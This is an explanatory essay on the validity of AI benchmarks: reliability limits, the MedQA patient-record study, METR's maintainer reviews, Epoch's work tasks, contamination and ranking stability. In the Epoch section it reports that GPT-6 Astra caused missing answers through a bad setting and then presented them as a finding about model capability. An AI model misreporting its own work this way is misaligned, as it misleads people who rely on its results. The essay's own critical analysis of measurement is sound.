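Claude Fable 5.2, itself one of the models under test, attributed about 73% of all wrong answers to errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. A second model attributed 72% to perception and assigned the same cause as the first in 84% of cases. The share depends partly on the mix of items, since 58% of the prompts include an image. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also shows consistent weaknesses in models'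 perception.

The researchers kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so these scores do not estimate how often models fail in everyday use. The scores also do not show that models are less dependable than people. People working without calculators got 91% of the original prompts right, which is lower than the leading models' average on single attempts, and they were not asked to answer a family 16 times.

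### Criterion evidence and the limit set by unreliability

A benchmark can give very stable scores that predict nothing of interest. Criterion evidence is agreement between a score and an outcome outside the test, such as whether a programmer accepts a model's code. ADeLe's ratings and Kearns's model both predict benchmark results from other benchmark results, which is useful but doesn't show whether they can predict performance outside benchmarks.

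Random error in either measure weakens the correlation between them. If each score is an error-free score plus random error, and the errors are unrelated to each other and to the error-free scores, then

observed correlation = error-free correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the criterion)

Suppose a benchmark has a reliability of 0.8, and supervisors' ratings of the models' work have a reliability of 0.7 (invented figures). Even if error-free benchmark scores and error-free ratings correlated perfectly, the observed correlation would be only √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.75. If the observed correlation is 0.45, the correlation without measurement error is about 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60.

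The corrected figure helps show whether the benchmark and the ratings reflect the same thing. But a manager choosing a model has only the uncorrected scores, so 0.45 is the better guide to how useful the benchmark will be to them. With 30 independent models, the correction also widens the 95% interval for the correlation from about 0.11–0.70 to 0.14–0.93. The formula does not correct for shared errors, so if the same biased grader marked both the benchmark and the work, the observed correlation might be too high.

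### Medical exams and patient records

Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, collected criterion evidence for medical benchmarks. They reviewed the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years and found that 60% used public benchmarks made from medical exams. The most common was MedQA, which takes its multiple-choice questions, each describing a patient, from the United States Medical Licensing Examination.

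Scores on such exams have some established meaning for aspiring doctors. To find out what the scores mean for models, Alaa and colleagues used health records from a large academic medical centre. They classified the correct answer to each MedQA question as a drug or a diagnosis and converted it to a standard medical code. They then searched for ten doctors' notes that mentioned that drug or diagnosis in the assessment and plans section. This matched each question with ten real cases that seemed to need the same knowledge.

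The table shows the percentage of questions and cases that each model got right. The last column can be calculated from the others if every question has ten cases, but rounding makes the result approximate.

| | MedQA | All patient cases | Cases matched to questions it got right | Cases matched to questions it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75 | 36 | 45 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | 71 | 28 | 29 | 26 |
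| JSL MedLlama | 61 | 37 | 49 | 18 |
| Chimera Llama | 60 | 45 | 48 | 41 |
| Biomerge | 57 | 36 | 49 | 19 |
| Llama 3 | 54 | 48 | 56 | 39 |
| Orpomed | 49 | 24 | 38 | 11 |

Every model did worse on the patient cases than on the exam. Llama 3 came first on the cases although it was second from last on MedQA. Alaa and colleagues call the correlation between the two sets of scores modest, but across these seven models it is about −0.06. With so few models, the 95% interval is roughly −0.8 to 0.7. GPT-4 also failed to respond to many of the real notes, and without it the correlation rises to about 0.18. The study therefore provides no evidence that MedQA ranks models correctly for clinical use, but it is too small to rule that out.

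Alaa and colleagues also argue that a correct exam answer does little to predict how a model handles similar patients, because models did only slightly better on cases matched to questions they had answered correctly than on all cases. That comparison understates the difference, since "all cases" includes the matched ones. The last column allows a fairer comparison between cases whose matching question the model answered correctly and those whose matching question it did not. PMY MedLlama got 45% of the first group right and about 9% of the second, while GPT-4 got 29% and 26%. MedQA items therefore did predict which cases some models could handle, even though the overall scores did not rank the models correctly.

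The researchers found several differences that could explain the weak prediction. Unlike a patient's notes, MedQA lists possible answers, and all the models did worse on MedQA when it offered more options. Real notes contain far more medical concepts, many of them irrelevant to the decision. MedQA also has too many questions about diagnosis relative to treatment, a case of construct underrepresentation.

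The criterion is also imperfect, since two patients who need the same drug may be quite different, and Alaa and colleagues accept that there may be better ways to match cases. A model might also suggest a reasonable treatment that the doctor did not choose. Without knowing how often doctors would agree on these cases, we can't tell how high the correlation could have been. The researchers propose that hospitals run such comparisons on their own records and publish only the results, which would provide more cases without exposing patients' data.

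### Benchmark scores and real work

In software, researchers can measure how unreliable the criterion is. SWE-bench Verified gives models real problems from open-source projects and checks their fixes with automated tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four people who maintain three of these projects whether they would accept the fixes. They reviewed 296 fixes from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They also rejected about a third of 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted.

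METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by the human rate of 68%, so that a raw rate of 34% became 50%. After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points lower than the benchmark score on average. The maintainers rejected some fixes for poor style, some because they broke something else, and some because they did not solve the problem. The automated tests only partly covered these requirements.

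The size of the gap is less certain than METR's error bars suggest, because they leave out the uncertainty in the human rate. That rate is based on only 47 fixes and has a 95% interval of about 55% to 81%, so a raw rate of 34% could correspond to between 42% and 62%. METR also notes that each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas programmers usually revise their work. OpenAI warns that automated tests may also be too strict, since programmers wrote many of them to check one particular fix. But METR checked 27 problems and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

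More recent models do better, but their work often still needs correction. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from their own jobs at Epoch AI and marked the results against the standard for employees. The test covered six models and 11 tasks, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average, but a human employee would have had to redo or revise every task.

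One of the failures was a measurement error. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models' capabilities.

The Epoch Capabilities Index put GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 in joint first place and Fable 5.1 slightly lower, although Fable 5.1 tied for first on the work tasks. Eleven tasks are too few to draw a strong conclusion from that difference. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that the two models then leading the index also fell short of the employee standard. A benchmark can rank models correctly without showing whether any of them is good enough. Showing that requires finding the score at which the work becomes acceptable, which may differ from task to task.

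The choice of tasks affects this evidence too. Hong and colleagues removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Dropping tasks that models have mastered keeps the test difficult but makes its average score underestimate how much of Epoch's work AI can do. Results also go out of date quickly. When the Remote Labor Index came out, the best system completed 2.5% of its freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, partly because of better software around the model.

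### Contamination and freshly written items

Contamination, or prior exposure to test items, can leave a score stable but useless for predicting other performance. A model that has memorised an answer will give it in every run, and every grader will mark it correct.

Suppose a model solves 60% of new problems of a certain kind, but 100 of a benchmark's 500 items were in its training data and it gets 95% of those right. Its score is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 95% = 67%, which overestimates its success on new problems by 7 points. If another model solves 64% of new problems and had none of the items in its training data, the benchmark ranks the two models in the wrong order.

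Removing copied questions from the training data would not prevent "benchmaxxing", Epoch AI's term for prioritizing high benchmark scores while the underlying abilities lag.

To detect exposure, a builder can write a second set of items to the same specification and compare the scores. In an invented case with 500 old and 500 new items, model A falls from 85% to 83% and model B from 85% to 70%. The 95% interval for each fall is about 5 points either way, so chance could explain A's fall but not B's. The new items might be harder, so the builder should also test people, or a model that finished training before the old items appeared. If that model scores the same on both sets, exposure or narrow practice is the likely reason for B's fall.

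Humanity's First Exam provides part of such a comparison for recent models. Kelly and colleagues wrote its prompts between May and July 2026, and 16 of the 18 models came out afterwards. Newer models still did better. Claude Fable 5.2 got 93.4% of single attempts right, compared with 85.7% for Fable 5.1. Memorisation probably doesn't explain the improvement, because the prompts were new and still unpublished. But the study had no older set of matching items, so its results can't show how much exposure inflates scores on well-known benchmarks.

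In about 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, overlooking the detail the researchers had changed. The same response would have counted as correct on a benchmark containing only the well-known version.

Epoch AI has also found improvement on unfamiliar material, using puzzles from a game whose name it keeps secret. It thinks companies are unlikely to have trained their models on that game, so practice with it probably doesn't explain the gains. Skills learned from other games might explain them, but users would benefit from those skills too.

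Developers can train models on prompts once they are public, so Kelly and colleagues kept 432 of their 544 new prompts private. If later models improve much more on the 112 public prompts than on the private ones, training on the public prompts will be a likely cause.

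## Judging what a published benchmark supports

Kelly and colleagues can watch for exposure because they hold the private prompts. Most readers have only a paper, a table of scores and somebody's claim about them. They can still work out how much of the claim to accept:

1. Write the claim down in full, including the ability, the kind of work and any comparison with people or other models.
2. List the inferences that lead from the score to the claim.
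3. Look for evidence for each inference, in the paper or elsewhere.
4. Narrow the claim until it no longer depends on an inference that lacks evidence.

This procedure is a simple form of argument-based validation, which the psychometrician Michael Kane developed for educational tests. Kane wanted testers to set out their reasoning from scores to conclusions as an explicit argument and then examine its most doubtful steps. An ambitious claim involves more steps than a modest one and needs much more evidence.

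### From a score to a decision

Suppose a law firm reads that a model scored 80% on a benchmark of 200 questions about contracts, and wonders whether to let the model review contracts. Arguing from the score that it should requires four inferences.

| Inference | What the firm has to assume | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The marks reflect how well the model answered | Checks on the answer key and the grader |
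| Generalisation | The model would do about as well on other questions of this kind | The number of items, how the builders chose them, results on fresh items |
| Extrapolation | Models that do well on the questions also do well on real contracts | Results on real work |
| Decision | This performance is good enough for the firm's purpose | The cost of mistakes, and how well the alternatives perform |

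If the scoring is sound and the questions are a random sample, the model would get between about 74% and 86% of similar questions right. That range doesn't measure how well the model reviews real contracts. The firm could test the model on 50 of its own contracts. If the model reviewed 31 correctly, the firm could claim a success rate of 62% on such contracts, with a 95% interval of roughly 49% to 75%. That might be useful to a firm whose lawyers check every review, but it is too low for a firm that sends reviews straight to clients.

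Strong support for one inference can't make up for weak support for another. If the answer key were wrong on a tenth of the questions, a larger sample would make the estimated score more precise but wouldn't remove the error caused by the key.

### How far the claim goes beyond the measurement

In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) adapt this way of thinking to AI. They first ask whether the claim is about a criterion or a construct. They use "criterion" for anything that people can measure directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular textbook. Mathematical reasoning is an example of a construct. They then ask whether the benchmark measured the same thing the claim is about. If it didn't, they ask whether the score supports the claim directly or only by way of a construct.

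Which evidence matters most depends on the claim. Every claim needs evidence that the items cover the right content and that the results hold in the setting where people will rely on them. A claim about a different criterion also needs evidence that the score predicts that criterion. A claim about a construct needs the most evidence, including convergent and discriminant evidence.

Their main example is GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions, and three claims that people might base on it.

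The narrowest claim is that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The benchmark supports this claim fairly well, because experts wrote the questions and experts do much better on them than non-experts. Salaudeen and colleagues would still ask whether the questions neglect some subfields, and whether models do as well on other multiple-choice science tests.

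The second claim is that the model can answer specialised scientific questions in general, not just multiple-choice questions in three subjects. To support it, Salaudeen and colleagues want correlations with real graduate exams and studies that track the model's performance on later scientific work. They also count the experts' accuracy as strong evidence, which seems too generous. That accuracy shows that the questions separate trained people from untrained ones, but a model may reach its answers in another way. Models also do worse on GPQA-Diamond without the answer options, so a multiple-choice score is not enough to show that a model can answer questions in general.

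The third claim is that the model has a general reasoning ability. Supporting it would require evidence that GPQA scores agree with other tests of reasoning and do not simply reflect knowledge or memorised text. The GPQA paper does not provide this evidence. Zhou and colleagues rated the demands of GPQA and attributed most of its difficulty to specialist knowledge, which counts against the claim.

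Salaudeen and colleagues object to rejecting a benchmark because it fails to support the most ambitious claim. They also think prediction can sometimes be enough to justify using one. If scores on olympiad problems reliably predicted accuracy on textbook linear algebra, people could use them for that purpose without agreeing on what mathematical reasoning is. Messick, who treated all evidence about a score as evidence about its meaning, would have been less comfortable with this. In practice, the correlation can fail. Once developers start training for the olympiad problems, scores on them may rise without any improvement in linear algebra, and someone who never asked why the two were correlated will have no warning.

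The required evidence also depends on what could go wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues would demand stringent evidence and independent replication before anyone relied on a model's reasoning for medical triage, but much less for a puzzle game. The same score and claim can therefore justify using a model in the game but not for triage.

### The evidence in 445 benchmark papers

This evidence is often missing. Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from six conferences, three in machine learning (2018 to 2024) and three in language processing (2020 to 2024). They narrowed these to 2,189 with a keyword search and then to 522 by screening with GPT-4o mini. Experts chose the final 445.

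Twenty-nine reviewers coded the papers on how each one defined its target, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its claims. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, and their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scale uses the same formula as the correction for guessing, so a score of 0.524 on a yes-or-no question would mean agreeing about 76% of the time. Because this agreement is only moderate, differences of a few percentage points between the figures mean little.

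- **Definitions.** 78.2% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only about 41% of all the papers therefore gave a widely agreed definition.
- **Sampling.** 12.3% relied entirely on convenience sampling, which means taking whatever items were easy to get. Another 27.0% used it as part of their strategy, though elsewhere the paper gives 27.0% as the total.
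- **Statistics.** 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.
- **Validity.** 53.4% offered some evidence that the benchmark measured its target.

The last figure is less reassuring than it looks because the reviewers counted fairly weak evidence, such as authors suggesting that their design better captured what users want. The 31.2% of papers credited with a comparison to a more realistic setting is also less reassuring than it looks. According to the detailed coding, only 23 papers made such a comparison, and in another 119 the reviewers judged the benchmark itself to be realistic.

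The reviewers recorded 435 cases in which a paper's claims stayed within its own definition, and only 18 in which they did not. This result is more favourable to benchmark builders, although loose definitions are easy to stay within. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers based on Salaudeen and colleagues' work, says that overgeneralising from benchmarks is common. If both the count and the guide are right, much of the overgeneralising must happen after publication, when other people quote the score without the definition.

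The review covers papers only up to 2024, so it can't show whether practice has improved since. It also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some of the most widely quoted. It records what authors reported, so a benchmark may be better than its paper suggests.

Bean and colleagues turn their findings into eight recommendations, each of which guards against a different mistake.

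| Recommendation | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Readers take the same word to mean different abilities |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Models lose marks for formatting or for misreading complicated instructions |
| Build a representative dataset | Items that were easy to collect stand in for a task they don't resemble |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | A new benchmark inherits the faults of an old one |
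| Prepare for contamination | Models score well because they have seen the items |
| Compare models statistically | People take a chance difference for a real one |
| Analyse the errors | Nobody notices that models fail for reasons unrelated to the target |
| Justify the benchmark's validity | Nobody explains why the task is evidence of the ability |

Each recommendation comes with a checklist. Bean and colleagues suggest that benchmark authors publish their answers in an appendix and explain any item they skipped, which would save readers much of the work of searching for this information.

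### Two claims about GSM8K

Bean and colleagues apply their recommendations to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, which they chose partly because it does many things well. People have used its scores to claim that models can solve school word problems and that models can reason logically. The arguments for these two claims start with the same inferences, but their later inferences differ.

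GSM8K's scoring is mostly sound because the answers are short and their format is simple. But a model can set a problem up correctly and still get the arithmetic wrong. The GSM8K paper notes this problem, and its own model used a calculator. Bean and colleagues would rather build the help into the benchmark, for example by letting models answer with an expression that the scoring program evaluates. Until every model gets the same help, only scores from the same setup are comparable.

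The evidence that GSM8K scores generalise is mixed. The benchmark's creators had new problems written from a diverse set of prompts, had people check them, and reported results over several runs. They did not keep any problems private or include a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps developers find a test and remove it from their training data. When other researchers later wrote similar problems, models did significantly worse on them. Bean and colleagues think contamination has probably helped raise GSM8K scores over time.

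A model with a high score can therefore probably solve most school word problems of this kind, but the score may overstate how many. Bean and colleagues call GSM8K "generally valid" for this purpose, which is fair for the claim that a model is good at such problems but too generous for the claim that it solves 95% of them. Even a true 95% might be too low for a teacher who wants answer sheets, because if mistakes were independent, 64% of 20-problem sheets would contain at least one.

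The claim about logical reasoning needs a further inference, and the evidence for it is weak. The creators say that the problems are hard because they combine reading comprehension with logical reasoning, but they did not measure the two separately or analyse the models' errors. Bean and colleagues suggest rating how much of each skill every problem demands, following Zhou and colleagues, who rated GSM8K's reasoning demands as low.

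Some evidence suggests that GSM8K measures more than general knowledge. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compared how ten well-known benchmarks rank models and found that the weakest agreements were all between GSM8K and older knowledge tests. Differences in logical reasoning could explain this, but so could differences in arithmetic skill or practice with word problems, so the result supports only a claim about school mathematics.

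### Rankings and score levels

Even when a benchmark's scores are in doubt, its ranking of models may still be sound. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt has made the best-known case for this. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) starts from critics' complaints, including that researchers overfit to fixed test sets and that results transfer poorly to the real world. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and considers them fundamentally broken but fixable. He wants to explain why they have driven progress despite their flaws.

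Much of his explanation is that rankings carry over from one dataset to another even when scores do not. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a summary on the website of his institute, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a test of this. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data, making it as unlike ImageNet as they could apart from its size. They then trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet. The summary concludes that rankings are the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks.

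Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* distinguishes two uses of benchmarks. A researcher who wants to know whether a change improved a model uses a benchmark as a compass, and only the direction of the change in score has to be right. Someone who wants to know whether a model is good enough uses it as a certificate, which requires the level of the score to be right. Defenders and critics of benchmarks often have different uses in mind. The lab adds that a benchmark can also get the direction wrong, so a ranking needs evidence too.

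For language models, that evidence is weaker than ImageNot might suggest. In the ImageNot experiment, every design was trained on the same data. Companies train language models on different data and seldom say what it contains, and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems accepts that this now threatens rankings as well. Hardt's own experiments with Zhang and Dominguez-Olmedo also found that benchmarks agreed much better on the order of models once every model had received the same training for each benchmark. His defence of rankings is therefore strongest for models that have had equal preparation, which a reader of a public leaderboard usually can't check.

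Zhu's study shows how a claim about amounts can go wrong even when the ranking behind it is correct. Zhu studied how fast the cost of a given level of AI capability has fallen. New models tend to cost about as much as the ones they surpass, so that rate depends on how much better they are. Zhu put the models on one capability scale using 64 benchmarks, including ten anchors connecting older models with newer ones.

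An invented example shows why the spacing of such a scale matters. Model A costs $1, model B costs $2, and a new model C also costs $2. Two scales rank the models in the same order but space them differently. The first scale puts A, B and C at 0, 1 and 2. One unit of capability doubles the price, so C would be expected to cost $4, and the price of capability has fallen by 50%. The second scale puts them at 0, 2 and 3. Doubling the price now takes two units, so C would be expected to cost about $2.83, and the fall is only 29%.

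Zhu found something similar in the real data. Zhu audited the scale using Kane's four inferences, and the scale failed at the first. Six of the nine anchors that Zhu could test, including GSM8K, behaved differently for models from different release years. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so might other differences between models from different years. Rebuilding the scale without those six anchors barely changed the ranking of 496 models (rank correlation 0.998), but it changed the estimated yearly fall in price a good deal.

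| How Zhu treated error in the capability scores | Yearly fall, all anchors | Yearly fall, six removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored it | 59% | 32% |
| Pulled uncertain scores towards the average | 53% | 30% |
| Drew many plausible scores for each model | 40% | 29% |

In natural logarithms, which Zhu uses for the calculations, the yearly rate drops by 0.51, 0.40 and 0.17. The first two drops are statistically clear. The third comes from the method Zhu had chosen in advance and has an interval from −0.32 to 0.67, so it could be chance. That method tends to understate how strongly price depends on capability, which would also hide some of the effect. Zhu doesn't know which of the three is right. The safest reading is that removing suspect benchmarks can change an estimated amount a lot while hardly affecting the ranking.

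The 0.998 correlation between the two scales supports Hardt's claim less strongly than it appears to. The six benchmarks supply only about a fifth of the scores, so the two scales share most of their data, whereas ImageNot was an entirely new dataset. The models also range from very weak to very strong, which makes a high correlation easy to get.

Even a correlation of 0.998 among 496 models corresponds to a typical move of about nine places in the ranking. The strongest models may have moved less, because more benchmarks cover them and Zhu's scale is therefore more precise for them. Someone choosing between two models a few places apart would still do better to compare them directly on the same items, preferably items drawn from their own work.
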